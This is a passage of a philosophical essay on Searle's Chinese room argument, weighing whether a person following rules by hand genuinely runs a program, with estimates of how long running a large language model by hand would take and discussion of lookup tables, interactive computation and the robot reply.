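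So Searle has to claim that the operator's relation to P is closer than simulation. A principle David Chalmers offered in 1996 might help him. Under this principle, a simulation of a thing is a thing of the same kind when being of that kind depends only on how the parts of a system are organised. A simulated storm is not a storm, because a storm is wet and being wet depends on water. Running a program does seem to depend only on organisation, since the appeal of strong AI was that a program is a pattern that different materials can share.

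Whether the clerk preserves the adding machine's organisation depends on how finely that organisation is described. He preserves it if the relevant parts are jars A and B and the relevant moments are the ends of lines, but not if every bead and movement counts, because he has an extra jar and passes through extra stages. Chalmers's principle cannot determine which description is right for a program that is supposed to produce understanding. A believer in strong AI who wants to exclude the operator must say that the finer description matters, and should have an independent reason for saying so.

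### Filipović's dilemma

*Chinese room and program identity* argues that Sprevak can keep his conclusions only if he either gives up one part of his criticism or accepts one of the standard replies to Searle, in which case his criticism is no longer independent of those replies.

Sprevak grants that nothing in the room understands Chinese. If the operator's emulation of P counts as running it, then P runs in the room without producing understanding, so it is not the program that strong AI needs. To maintain that P could be that program, Sprevak has to deny that the operator runs it.

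If the operator simulates a machine that runs P, then something in the room runs P, made up of the marks on the paper and the operator's changes to them. If running P is enough for understanding, this simulated machine understands Chinese although the operator does not. This is the virtual mind reply, or something very close to it. To accept it, Sprevak would have to withdraw his concession that nothing in the room understands, and he would then not need his point about program portability.

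A third position is that nothing in the room runs P, because the operator runs an emulator and the simulated machine is no more a machine than a simulated storm is a storm. This is consistent and keeps both Sprevak's concession and his conclusion, but it requires a strict account of when two systems run the same program. On that account, the clerk has not run the tripling program, even though he reproduces every line in order and gets the right number of beads in both jars after each.

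In everyday use, two programmers who write merge sort in different languages have written two programs but used one algorithm, so an algorithm is less specific than a program, though more specific than a function. Perhaps the clerk and the adding machine likewise run different programs but the same algorithm. If understanding depends on the algorithm, the operator's emulation is good enough and Searle's generalisation holds. Sprevak's criticism is strongest if understanding depends on something at least as specific as a list of basic operations. Logicians have no agreed rule for deciding when two procedures are the same algorithm, so neither side can appeal to a settled definition.

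### Whether the operator runs anything

Sprevak allows that the operator can run some programs, but Jerry Fodor, one of the principal architects of the computational theory of mind, came to think that the operator runs none. In his 1980 comment on Searle, Fodor agreed that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having beliefs, but argued that a computer with the right causal connections to the world might have them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he changed his position in "Yin and Yang in the Chinese Room" (1991). He now held that a system is an instance of a Turing machine only if each symbol is the proximate cause of its effect, with nobody in between. In the room, the symbol affects a man, who writes the next symbol. On this view, the room is not an instance of the machine that a Chinese speaker's brain is, so its lack of understanding is irrelevant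 to whether a real instance would understand.

Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" of the criticisms he had met. He said Fodor claimed, without argument, that the man fails to carry out the steps of the program precisely because he sets out to do so.

Searle has the better argument here, although Fodor's condition is less arbitrary than Searle makes it sound. The operator differs from a processor in a way that might seem important, because he recognises the symbols, looks up a rule, understands the English and decides to comply. Nothing inside an electronic computer reads anything; its transistors change state in response to other transistors. But many transistors lie between a stored symbol and the next one that depends on it. If Fodor counted every intermediate event as an interruption, no computer would run a program either, so he needs a reason why a person cannot be one of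 the intermediate steps.

The usual accounts of running a program give no reason to deny that the operator in the room runs one. Searle later claimed that even a wall could count as running a word processor under some interpretation. Chalmers and Ned Block replied that a system runs a program only if its states would have changed in the right way given other inputs. The wall fails this test, but the operator passes because he would have followed different rules and sent out a different answer if the people outside had sent in a different question. On John Haugeland's account, running a program requires a causal process that reliably carries out the operations, with the right causal powers. Fodor might find support in the requirement for the right causal powers, but he would have to explain which of them a careful operator lacks.

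A case from the encyclopedia illustrates the difficulty. Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons one by one, and surgeons install artificial replacements, which Searle controls by radio from his room. When neighbouring neurons stimulate a replacement, a light comes on in the room, and Searle follows a program for working valves and switches so that the replacement releases the same chemicals as the original neuron would have. After the first operation, a person operates one link in Otto's brain. If Otto's brain ran a program before the operation, Fodor's condition seems to imply that it no longer does, although every other neuron works as before. A believer in strong AI would then have to say that Otto may have stopped understanding English because Searle operates one replacement neuron.

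Turing modelled his machine on a person who calculates by rule, but Fodor's condition also has the strange consequence that such a person was never an instance of the machine. Someone who followed three rules to turn ▲ ○ ▲ ▲ into ▲ ▲ ○ ○ would not have run the program for adding one. Fodor could reply that Turing needed people and machines only to compute the same functions. That is true of Turing's proof, but it is not a reason to believe the condition.

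*Demolishing Searle's Chinese Room* (2004) raises a different doubt about the operator. It takes no position on whether computers can understand and tries only to show that Searle's reasoning fails. It imagines taking the program out of the room. Searle is unchanged, but nobody answers the Chinese questions any more. So the room produced the answers, and Searle alone lacks the program that the computer has. His failure to understand Chinese therefore doesn't show whether the computer understands it.

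The test proves less than it seems to, because it has the same result for a computer. Deleting the program stops the answers but leaves the processor unchanged. Yet the processor does run the program, even though the program is stored in a separate memory, and a person can likewise run a program stored in a book. In some other cases, it is more natural to say that only the whole arrangement runs the program. In "The Game", a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium each perform a small calculation on numbers from their neighbours and pass on the result. The next day they learn that together they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian, though no single student ran the translation program. But Searle's operator performs every step himself, with the whole rule book in front of him, and Turing would have described him as carrying out the procedure.

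Searle could also have the operator memorise the rule book, which would put the program inside him. The 2004 article accepts that Searle himself would then produce the Chinese. It argues that he would therefore speak Chinese, and that he gives no independent reason to deny that he understands what he speaks. But Searle does give a reason, which is that he could recite an answer about a hamburger without knowing which of the words meant hamburger. Critics can question how much his own impression proves, but they would then be disputing his evidence rather than whether he runs the program.

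### What a strict test costs strong AI

The most defensible way to deny that the operator runs P is to hold that a system runs a program only if it has the program's basic operations as its own. This strict view threatens a doctrine that most believers in strong AI hold dear, expressed in a slogan Searle cited in *Scientific American* (1990), "the mind is to the brain as the program is to the hardware." The slogan is attractive because of implementation-independence, the claim that what matters about a computation is the same whatever physical system carries it out. If a careful pencil-and-paper emulation leaves out what matters, it is less clear that a computer would preserve it.

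Searle wrote in 2010 that "same implemented program" identifies a class of systems without specifying what they are made of. A strict test is compatible with this because it requires a certain set of basic operations, not a particular material. If an engineer built the adding machine out of water pipes, with a single operation for adding one tank to another, it would run the tripling program just as the original does.

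The practical consequences of the strict test are much more serious. Suppose that P is the program that a Chinese speaker's brain runs, and that its basic operations are whatever neurons do. An ordinary computer lacks those operations, so its programmers would have to build them out of the operations it does have, exactly as the clerk did with his jars. If the operator only simulates a machine that runs P, so does the computer, and its owner has no better claim than the operator to have created something that understands. Under the strict test, strong AI might not be true of any computer yet built. Daniel Dennett, who thinks that programming is precisely what could give something a mind, has held a similar position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he claimed in 1987 that it was empirically unlikely that the right sorts of program could run on anything but human brains.

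A believer in strong AI who went this far would disagree little with Searle in practice. Searle thought that an artefact would understand if it duplicated what brains do to cause understanding, and the strict believer thinks it would understand if it performed the brain's basic operations in the right order. They might well agree about every machine in a laboratory and differ only on whether "program" is a good name for what the machine must share with the brain.

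The believer could try to avoid this by supposing that P is a program for electronic computers. The computer has P's basic operations and the operator does not, so only the computer passes the test. For example, P might add two twenty-digit numbers in a single step, which a person has to do column by column. But in the simplest processors, the adding circuit also works from the rightmost digit to the left and passes each carry along, much as a schoolchild does. If somebody opened the adding machine and found a small mechanism moving beads one at a time by way of a third jar, it would be hard to maintain that the machine runs the tripling program while the clerk, who makes the same movements in the open, only simulates it.

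What counts as a basic operation therefore depends on the level at which someone describes the machine. Searle drew a far more radical conclusion in "The Critique of Cognitive Reason", where he argued that nothing has a program except relative to an observer. The example of the jars does not require that conclusion, because once someone has specified which operations are basic, whether a system performs them is a matter of fact. But a believer in strong AI has to say which level matters for understanding. Andy Clark, for instance, thought that Searle was right about programs like Schank's and that a theory of the mind should describe it in much finer units, closer to the level of a neural network.

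Describing P at a finer level does not obviously make it a program that a person can't run. If the inner workings of the adding circuit make no difference to understanding, the operator can simply add column by column. If they do make a difference, they belong in the description of P, which becomes a longer program with simpler operations. Near the bottom of a digital computer, these are the operations of logic gates, each of which takes one or two binary digits and returns another. A person can do any of them using a table of at most four rows. He would have to do them one at a time, while the circuit does many at once, but this is a difference in how a physical system carries out the operations, not in the list of operations. A defence of P that relies on this difference therefore depends on rejecting the process reading of the premise rather than the program reading. The process reading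 is much easier to reject, but rejecting it fits less comfortably with the idea that a program is all that understanding takes.

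## Programs too large and too slow for a person

A person can do the work of a logic gate by using a four-row table, but a program that converses in Chinese would need an enormous number of such steps. In 1980 nobody knew how many, because no such program existed. Language models can now hold such conversations, and some companies publish their models in full, so we can estimate how long a person would take to run one by hand.

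### One token by hand

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model consists mostly of parameters, numbers that its makers set by training it on large amounts of text. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), the model of that name has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active at any given step. The model has 128 specialised subnetworks, or "experts", and uses only four of them plus one shared expert at a time, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The company released the parameters for download on 29 October 2026, so someone could print this program's rule book.

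To produce a token, the model multiplies each active parameter by another number and adds the product to a running total, which makes roughly two operations per active parameter. If the operator takes ten seconds over each operation, one token takes him

2 × 52 billion × 10 seconds ≈ 1.04 trillion seconds ≈ 33,000 years.

That is about twice as long as he would need to sort a million cards by selection sort, and he would have produced at most one word.

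This estimate understates the time he would need. Ten seconds is fast for multiplying two numbers of several digits, and it leaves no time for sleep, mistakes or finding the right page. The count also omits choosing the experts and the final token, and comparing the current token with all the earlier ones, a task that grows as the conversation gets longer. He also has to put every token of the question through the model, so a question and answer totalling a hundred tokens would take him more than three million years.

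Just finding the right page would take a lot of work. Suppose he writes each parameter with five digits and fills his pages as Turing did, with fifty lines of thirty digits. The parameters then take up 3.5 billion pages, or seven million volumes of five hundred pages each. Nobody could memorise a rule book that size, but it is no bigger than a large national library.

Most of the delay comes from having only one operator. If eight billion people shared the operations equally, and nobody had to wait for anyone else's result, they would produce a token in a little over two minutes.

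### What Searle means by "could"

Searle can accept all of these figures. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he gives himself as an example of a computer that "could run the steps in the program" for a mental capacity, and by "could" he means possible in principle. The calculation doesn't contradict this, because every step is a multiplication or an addition that a schoolchild can do. The operator would need a very long life and a great deal of patience, but no new ability.

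A critic who thinks that strong AI is a claim about the actual laws of nature may object to supposing that Searle lives long enough to run the program. Searle could then borrow Turing's idea of a worker who leaves a note so that someone else can carry on. About 825 people, each working for forty years without a break, could produce the first token between them. This breaks no law of nature, but no single person would have run the program. Searle's evidence was that he could do everything the computer does and still report that he understood no Chinese. No member of the relay could give that report, because each would have done only a fraction of the work for one token.

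Whether the practical limits on running a program by hand matter depends on what Searle needs the operator for. These limits do not show that the program contains a step no person could perform, but they make it harder to say what the operator's experience would be like, because no one has ever had a similar experience.

### Whether a slow mind is still a mind

Some philosophers think slowness matters for a different reason. Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, calls speed "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to look after itself is not intelligent in practice, however complex it is. He compares two machines that run the same program, one fast and the other about a million times slower and made of beer cans tied together with string. Only the fast one can guide a body through the world, and Dennett suggests that this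 could be a reason to call it a mind.

Dennett separates two claims that people easily confuse. Searle claims that no program by itself could produce mental states with content. The other claim is that no electronic computer could be programmed to control the quick, intelligent behaviour of a normal human being. Dennett is not convinced of this second claim, but he thinks it could be true simply because computers might be too slow. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski had estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a hundred thousand times more than the parallel computers of the day. If the molecules inside each neuron also process information, a chip that had to simulate them might never keep up. Dennett admits that this idea is speculative, and reports that another neuroscientist, Rodolfo Llinás, told him neurons could not exploit their molecules' speed. Single AI chips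 can now perform about 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so Sejnowski's figure no longer looks like much of an obstacle, though nobody knows whether it was right.

For Dennett, the speed that matters is speed relative to the surroundings. He says that if everything important in the universe happened a hundred times more slowly, a mind could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. This makes his point less damaging to the Chinese room than it first appears, because the operator only exchanges written notes with the people outside, and they would find his replies prompt if they were slowed down as much as he is. Slowing those people down would not help a program that has to catch a ball or steer a car, because the ball and the car would still move at their usual speed.

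The appeal to speed also creates a problem for strong AI. Dennett writes that having the right program is not enough unless it can run at the right speed. He sees this as a point about engineering, and thinks most believers in strong AI would agree that the brain's biology matters only because it makes the brain fast. But strong AI, as Searle defined it, holds that running the program is sufficient, and the slow operator does run it. Anyone who disqualifies him for being slow concedes that the program alone is not sufficient. The concession would not help Searle much, because on this view the program needs speed, which a computer can have, rather than anything biological.

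A believer in strong AI can avoid the concession by accepting that slow minds are possible, and the philosopher Tim Maudlin's account of computation supports this. In *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), Maudlin argues that to run a Turing machine's table, a physical system needs only enough distinguishable states, the ability to read and change the tape, and enough structure to ensure that it would respond correctly to other inputs. He sets no minimum speed, and he holds that extreme slowness violates no necessary condition of thought. If running a certain program produces a toothache, a slow machine would take longer to have it. Marvin Minsky had said something similar about the room in 1980, suggesting that the operator and the Chinese speaker might have separate experiences "perhaps along different time scales".

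Maudlin argues that no acceptable computational theory of consciousness is possible, but his argument does not depend on slowness. His account of what strong AI implies is more natural than Dennett's, because if the program is what matters, running it slowly should give the same result later.

### The luminous room

Slowness could also mislead people about the room without changing what happens in it. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland replied to Searle in *Scientific American* in 1990. They agreed that the room does not understand Chinese, but thought his argument exploited people's ignorance of how understanding works. They compared his argument to one about a "luminous room", summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which someone waves a magnet, sees no light, and concludes that Maxwell's electromagnetic theory of light must be false.

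The conclusion is wrong because waving a magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but they oscillate far too slowly for anyone to see. A hand might move the magnet back and forth three times a second, whereas visible light oscillates about 500 trillion times a second, more than a hundred trillion times faster. The operator is similarly slow, since a computer that ran Mistral's model at fifty tokens a second would be about fifty trillion times faster than he is. Steven Pinker made the same point in 1997, arguing that Searle had slowed the computation down until people no longer recognised it as understanding.

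The comparison with light is a good reason to distrust the impression that nothing so slow and laborious could be understanding, but it is not a reason to think that the room does understand. Physicists had independent evidence that light is an electromagnetic wave, including that Maxwell's equations predicted its speed. Nobody has comparable evidence that understanding is a kind of computation.

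Searle can also deny that he relies on the room's appearance. Maudlin distinguishes his own argument from what he calls "the ploy of funny instantiation", in which a philosopher describes a computer made of windmills or old beer cans and invites readers to agree that it couldn't be conscious. Maudlin gives such reactions no weight, since he finds it just as baffling that neurons could produce a toothache. But he notes that Searle's version puts a conscious person at the centre, and this person can report that he doesn't understand Chinese. A person who multiplied faster would presumably report the same thing. Speeding him up would not resolve whether his report establishes anything about the room.

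### Refusing to imagine the room

French (2000), in *The Chinese Room*, objects to Searle's argument before it reaches the operator's ignorance, because he thinks the laws of nature rule out the room itself. He compares it to an argument that begins by supposing that cows are as big as the moon, and he thinks nobody is obliged to listen to the rest of such an argument. He accepts suppositions that are merely false, such as a thirty-hour working week, but thinks that one the laws of nature rule out may be no use for discovering truths about the real world, even if it is logically possible.

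French's objection is about whether the rules could be written, and has little to do with the operator's speed. French swaps the languages, so that a man called Wu, who reads no English, has to answer questions from a native speaker called Sue. Sue has already asked many English speakers how good a name "Flugly" would be for a child's teddy bear, and how good a surname for a glamorous film star. She has also asked them whether a mouthful of Coca-Cola feels more like pins and needles or like cold water on the head, and French found that people overwhelmingly choose pins and needles. Their answers follow a pattern because they have grown up with the same language and similar bodies. French argues that nobody could write rules for every question of this kind, and that the rules would take up "essentially an infinite amount of space". Sue could therefore tell from Wu's answers that he was not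 a native speaker.

Language models have undermined much of this argument. French asks how the rules could have got into the room, and for a language model, training put them there. Nobody had to write down 1.05 trillion parameters, and they take up a finite amount of space. A model also doesn't need an entry for "Flugly", because it can break an unfamiliar word into smaller tokens and use what it has learned about those. We can test whether a model could match people's answers to a long list of questions about bodily sensations by asking it those questions.

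Even if French were right, he would not have shown that a computer can run a program that a person can't. If no rules could produce the right answers, a computer would fail Sue's test for the same reason Wu would. French accepts this, and thinks the room's impossibility proves Searle's point about traditional AI, which tried to build intelligence out of explicit rules.

The Polish science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem also refused to imagine the room, but he drew the opposite conclusion. Picha (2021), in *The Gramophone*, traces his objection to a machine Lem described in 1964, a planet-sized gramophone with perhaps a hundred trillion recorded answers, in which the sound of a question sets off the right recording. Lem thought a clever questioner could expose it by telling it a joke to see whether it got the point, then asking it to recall the joke, and then asking for a summary. Each new question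 depends on what came before, so the number of answers the machine must have ready grows out of control, which Picha calls a "conversational explosion".

In a 1996 essay, Lem made much the same complaint about the Chinese room. He thought its design was too naive to pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in written conversation. Since strong AI makes no claim about machines that fail the test, he concluded that the room was irrelevant to strong AI.

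French and Lem reach different verdicts because they interpret strong AI differently. If strong AI is the view that some program of this kind exists and understands, showing that no such program can exist refutes it. The failure of one badly designed machine does not refute it if it is only the view that whatever passes the test understands. But Lem's criticism applies to a machine that chooses a recording by the sound of a single question, and Searle never said that his rules worked like that. They could include instructions for the operator to keep notes and consult them. Mistral's model can process up to a million tokens at once, so when the questioner asks about an earlier joke, the joke is still part of the model's input.

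### Lookup tables and compact programs

Lem's gramophone is a lookup table, a program that stores its answers in advance and only has to find the right one. If only ten characters could sensibly come next at each point in a Chinese question, there would be a hundred trillion questions just fourteen characters long, enough to use up all of Lem's recordings.

A table can handle Lem's joke if it uses the whole conversation so far, not just the latest question, to find each reply. Ned Block described such a machine in 1981. (Picha calls it identical to Lem's gramophone, but Lem's gramophone responds only to the latest question.) *Zombies in Searle's Chinese Room* (Cutrona 2005) explains how a machine like Block's might be made. The programmers put a Chinese speaker called Zhang in the room and record his responses to every possible sequence of messages, resetting him to the same starting state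 each time. They store the results as a branching tree that covers every millisecond of his life. Searle would only have to follow the branches to give exactly the replies Zhang would have given.

If there are about 15,000 possible characters at each millisecond, as Cutrona assumes, then after nineteen milliseconds the tree has more branches than the visible universe has hydrogen atoms, which Cutrona puts at roughly 10⁷⁹. Storing only sensible conversations would only delay the problem, because even ten possibilities per character give 10⁸⁰ conversations of eighty characters.

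A compact program works out its replies from a much smaller set of rules. Cutrona estimates that a program simulating Zhang's whole brain would need a little over 2 × 10²⁰ bits. His figures for what each connection in the brain requires are guesses, but even if they were too low by a factor of a billion, the program would still be far smaller than the tree.

| Rule book | Contents | Approximate size |
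|---|---|---|
| Lem's gramophone | One recording for each question | 10¹⁴ recordings |
| Table for conversations of 80 characters | One entry for each sensible conversation | 10⁸⁰ entries |
| Cutrona's brain simulation | A description of every neuron and connection | 2 × 10²⁰ bits |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion parameters of 16 bits each | 1.7 × 10¹³ bits |

The gap between a lookup table and a language model widens as the conversation gets longer. If there are k sensible choices for each character, a table for conversations of n characters needs kⁿ entries. With ten choices, that is 10⁴⁰ entries for forty characters and 10⁸⁰ for eighty. In a standard language model, the parameters stay the same and the work grows roughly as an + bn², where a and b are constants and the bn² term comes from comparing each token with the earlier ones. Doubling the length therefore multiplies the work by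 four at most. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in 2011 that philosophers should take this kind of difference seriously. An exponentially growing table shows that a finite program could in principle converse fluently, but it is almost no evidence about programs that could exist.

The operator is some fifty trillion times slower than a computer running the same compact program, but that factor stays about the same however long the conversation lasts. The table would require a larger universe for every few extra characters of conversation, whereas the compact program only requires a person who lives long enough. A critic who rejects the table as impossible therefore needs a separate reason to reject the operator.

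The table is also a poor substitute for the program that strong AI needs. Cutrona thinks the table plainly understands nothing, and uses it to show that a system can pass the Turing test without having a mind. He thinks the brain simulation would have a mind, and that Searle's ignorance of Chinese while running it would be irrelevant. Readers who picture the operator looking up ready-made answers may be judging the table when Searle needs them to judge the simulation.

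### Learning from a small rule book

In 2009 the computer scientist Hector Levesque asked whether someone could follow a compact rule book without learning what it was about. In his "summation room", a person who cannot add uses a book to find the sum of twenty ten-digit numbers. A book that listed every answer would need 10²⁰⁰ entries and could not exist, so the book would have to explain a method, such as adding the digits column by column and carrying. Levesque argued that a person who mastered that book would have learned to add. A Chinese rule book small enough to exist might likewise teach its reader Chinese, in which case the situation Searle describes is impossible.

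This challenges Searle's assumption that the operator would remain ignorant, not his assumption that the operator could run the program. It is less convincing if the person doesn't know that the marks are numbers. Someone who changed ▲ ○ ▲ ▲ to ▲ ▲ ○ ○ by following three rules could not tell whether the program had added one or subtracted one. From a longer book with ten unfamiliar marks, he could learn to produce the right row every time without learning that the result was a sum. He would then be able to add for anyone who wrote out a problem in those marks, but he couldn't use the method to count the apples in two baskets. Searle's operator has the first kind of ability in Chinese and says he lacks the second.

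How much the operator might learn also depends on how the programmers wrote the rules. An attentive operator might gradually learn some grammar from a book like the one Searle described in 1980, which matches Chinese symbols to one another by their shapes. He would learn far less from Mistral's parameters, because he would see Chinese characters only when he turned the question into numbers and the final numbers back into text. Between those two steps, he would have 33,000 years of arithmetic to do for every token.

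## Programs that need a clock, sensors or interruptions

The operator's rule book may not help him answer the question "What is the time?", however long he has to work on it. The correct reply depends on when the question arrives, so a rule that gives a fixed answer would be wrong for almost the whole day. Hanoch Ben-Yami (1993), in *A note on the Chinese Room*, concludes from this that the room Searle describes is impossible. He argues that a genuine Chinese speaker must be able to answer such questions, and that a man who follows only syntactical rules can't. Ben-Yami considers several ways of giving the room this ability and concludes that the room would understand in every case.

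### Telling the operator the time

The simplest way to give the room a clock is to hang one on the wall and add a rule in English telling the operator to look at it when certain characters arrive and copy the characters listed beside the hour. The operator would learn some Chinese this way, because he would soon realise that the question is about the time, but he would learn it from the English word "clock" and what he already knows about clocks. Searle's argument is about rules that identify symbols only by their shapes, so it does not cover a rule that sends the operator to look at a clock.

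The programmers could disguise the clock instead. A machine outside could push a slip through a slot every minute with the current time in Chinese characters, and the rule would be to copy the latest slip when asked the time. The operator would give the right answer. He might notice that the slips repeat every day, but he wouldn't need to. If anything now understands the question, the room does, not the operator. But a telephone speaking clock also gives callers the right time, and few people would say that it understands them. Ben-Yami could answer that the room, unlike the speaking clock, can also work out whether the questioner has missed a train. That is a real difference, but it comes from the rest of the program, and Searle denied that the rest of the program understood anything before the slips arrived.

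The people outside could also write the time on every question. Companies that run chatbots often do something similar by adding the date to the model's input. Or the operator could start from a time printed in the rule book and count his steps. If every step took exactly ten seconds, he could calculate the time from the count. But if he stopped for lunch, he would follow every rule and still give the wrong answer, because the rules don't determine how long a step takes.

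A Chinese speaker probably doesn't have to be able to tell the time, either. A native speaker asked the time while locked in a windowless room without a watch would have to reply, "I don't know, I haven't got a watch", and the operator's rule book could contain that reply too. If somebody brought in a clock, the speaker could use it to answer the question, but the operator couldn't. This difference is a better reason to doubt that the operator understands Chinese than to doubt that the room is possible.

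### Functions and ongoing processes

To answer the question about the time, a program needs something from outside while it is running. Petters and Jung (2018) argue in *From the Chinese Room Argument to the Church-Turing Thesis* that the Church–Turing thesis does not cover such programs. They accept the thesis only for computations that start with a complete, finite input and turn it into an output without interruption. Early computers worked this way, taking in a batch of punched cards and printing a result. Many programs now receive input at unexpected moments, run without ever finishing, read a real-time clock, use random numbers from a hardware device, or have their own rules changed as they run. Petters and Jung conclude that Searle cannot use the thesis to extend his argument to all of these programs.

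They distinguish between functions and processes. Doubling is a function, because 3 always gives 6. A shop till that shows a running total is an ongoing process. If the shopkeeper enters 3 twice, the till shows 3 and then 6, so what it shows is not a function of the latest entry alone.

Perhaps the two entries could count as a single input, and the two replies as a single output. If the entries are a and b, the till turns (a, b) into (a, a + b), which is a function. But some functions of this kind do not describe any possible till. A person who has both numbers can easily turn (a, b) into (b, a), whereas a till would have to show b before anyone had entered it. The replies of an ongoing process must have the form

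(g(a), h(a, b)),

where g and h are functions and the first reply depends only on the first entry. The shopkeeper might also choose b after seeing the first reply, in which case nobody could write out the whole input in advance.

The second reply also depends on how much memory the till has. With none, it can use only b. With one binary digit, it can report whether the total so far is odd or even, and with unlimited memory it can report the total however large it gets. Petters and Jung point out that more memory of this kind makes a process strictly more powerful, and that computer scientists have not agreed on a "most powerful" kind of process the way they have agreed on the Turing machine for computing functions. They therefore say that the thesis has no counterpart for processes.

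They draw on the computer scientists Dina Goldin and Peter Wegner. In *Interactive foundations of computing*, Wegner argued that Turing machines cannot model interaction because it is "not expressible by a finite initial input string". Goldin and Wegner's *The Church-Turing Thesis: Breaking the Myth* (2005) attacks what it calls the "Strong Church–Turing Thesis", the belief that Turing machines capture all computation. It traces this belief to the punched-card era, when textbooks adopted the Turing machine as a model of what real computers did.

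Some computer scientists disagreed. Cockshott and Michaelson (2007), in *Are there new models of computation*, disputed a related claim by Wegner and Eugene Eberbach that interactive machines overcome the limits of Turing machines. Scott Aaronson, in *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, called Wegner and Goldin's case a simple misunderstanding and parodied it with a Turing machine attached to a toaster. This machine can make toast, which an ordinary Turing machine can't, but that doesn't threaten the Church–Turing thesis.

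Petters and Jung make a more modest claim than the one Aaronson mocks. In a later preprint, *We should only look for the Computational Mind* (2024), they list seven ways in which real computing goes beyond Turing machines, and say that none of them makes new functions computable. Their examples therefore don't challenge the function reading of the premise. To challenge the program reading, they would need an interactive program that a person cannot run.

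### Interrupting the operator

A person can easily do what the till does with pencil and paper. The other features on Petters and Jung's list are not much harder to add to the room.

| What the program needs | In a computer | In the room |
|---|---|---|
| Input during a run | The processor saves its place, deals with the input and resumes | The operator notes his place, deals with a new slip and resumes |
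| A run that never ends | The processor keeps going | The operator, or a successor, keeps going |
| The time | A clock circuit supplies a number | A slip supplies a number |
| Random numbers | A hardware device supplies digits | A tossed coin supplies digits |
| New rules | New instructions replace old ones in memory | The operator pastes a new page over an old one |

The Church–Turing thesis may not cover interruptions and endless runs, but Turing's analysis of what a person can do by rule does. He describes a worker who stops and leaves a note for resuming the work, and a machine that prints 0 and 1 forever.

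The clock is a harder case. Petters and Jung (2024) give the example of a computer that measures the time between two mouse clicks to decide whether they make a double-click. With a limit of half a second, an operator who receives two slips marked 10:00:00.0 and 10:00:00.3 can subtract the times and reach the right verdict, even a week later. He needs the times as data, but he doesn't need to work quickly. He would have to work quickly if the program had to open a file before the user lost patience.

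This extends to any interactive program that handles only digital data. Suppose someone records every input a computer receives during a run, including clock readings and random digits, and the step at which each arrived. When the run ends, the record is a finite string of symbols. The operator can then repeat everything the program did from the beginning, taking each input from the record at the right step. Wegner is right that nobody could have written the whole string in advance, because some inputs were replies to the program's own outputs, but the operator needs it only afterwards. If the program never halts, he can do the same for any finite stretch of the run.

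Petters and Jung assume, as this argument requires, that all data is digital and that a Turing machine could simulate the elementary steps. They attribute the extra complexity to how the steps are ordered in time and how systems interact and obtain data from the world. The record preserves the order of the steps and the content of the data, but not how fast the steps happened or what the data came from.

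### Changing the rules

Petters and Jung (2018) concede that an interactive room need not show any more understanding than Searle's original, because the new information might be as unintelligible to the operator as the old Chinese symbols. They conclude that philosophers must check separately for each kind of program whether Searle's lesson applies.

Petters and Jung think the most promising case is a program that examines itself. In the programming language Java, a routine called with "3 + 4" receives only the result, 7, just as it would if the call contained "7". In Lisp, another programming language, a routine can examine the expression itself. Similarly, the operator in the room could be instructed to study his own rule book and look for rules that tend to occur together, or that suggest a task is nearly over. Petters and Jung think that a kind of meaning could emerge from these patterns,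 and that people outside the room could help the operator connect it to the Chinese symbols.

Whether this helps depends on how the instructions are written. If they tell the operator to look for interesting patterns, he has to use his own intelligence, so what he learns isn't evidence of what the program could do without him. If they spell out the search, he can count how often rule 40 follows rule 12 and enter the result in a table. He will then know something about his rule book, but not which character means hamburger. With enough outside help he might well learn some Chinese, as people do from teachers, but he would be relying on what he already understands about language and about what teachers are trying to do.

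### The robot reply

In the table, the time arrives in the room on a slip of paper, so something other than the operator had to read a clock. Searle discussed a version of this problem in 1980 as the robot reply, an objection he attributed to Yale. According to this reply, a computer that only exchanges written symbols may not understand anything, but one that controls a robot with a television camera, arms and legs could, because it could connect the word for hamburger with hamburgers.

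Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's retelling, the camera's data arrive as binary digits on a ticker tape, and he follows the rule books to handle them. Either way, he has more symbols to process and is no closer to understanding Chinese. Clock readings could reach him the same way.

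It is fair to let a separate device do the camera's work for the operator, because a digital computer also relies on separate devices for its input. In an ordinary computer, a quartz crystal vibrates at a steady rate, a circuit counts the vibrations, and the program contains an instruction to fetch the count. If the crystal runs slow, the computer gives the wrong time even though it follows its program correctly. Both the program and the operator need something else to supply the number.

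This matters because Searle's conclusion was about what a program can do alone. In 1999 he wrote that if the man in the room does not come to understand Chinese by running the program, no digital computer does so "solely on that basis". If Ben-Yami is right, and a room with a clock understands Chinese while a room without one doesn't, then the clock contributes something the program lacks, as Searle would expect. Searle made the same point about the robot reply, which he said tacitly concedes that cognition is more than formal symbol manipulation. Some of his critics accept this. The philosopher Tim Crane argued in *The Mechanical Mind* (1995) that meaning "might begin to get a foothold" if the outside world had some impact on the room, and added that this concedes that thinking cannot be simply symbol manipulation.

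A program carries out the same steps whether its sensor readings are live or identical ones recorded last year. A believer in strong AI could object that the program has to receive live readings, and that an operator using the recording is not really running it. But if live readings produce understanding and identical recorded ones do not, the difference lies in where the symbols came from, which is not part of the program.

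### What the operator leaves to the robot

The process reading of the premise fails for robots. The operator is too slow to steer a robot across a busy road, and he cannot turn light into digits by following rules for symbols. He could look out of a window and write down what he saw, but then he would be using his own eyes. Crane also thinks the operator would soon work out what the symbols meant if he acted among Chinese speakers.

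These limits do more to weaken Searle's second claim about the robot, that it has no mental states of the relevant kind. Searle answered the systems reply by imagining that he had memorised the whole system, but he cannot memorise a camera. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, the robot is asked in Chinese what it sees and replies "I see you!", while Searle, asked the same question in English over the telephone, complains about the same four walls. His report is honest, but he handles only the symbols, and those who think the robot has mental states believe that the camera and limbs matter too. Stevan Harnad, who defends Searle against the systems reply, also thinks that symbols need sensors and limbs to connect them with the world.

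## Neural networks, analogue and quantum computers, and oracle machines

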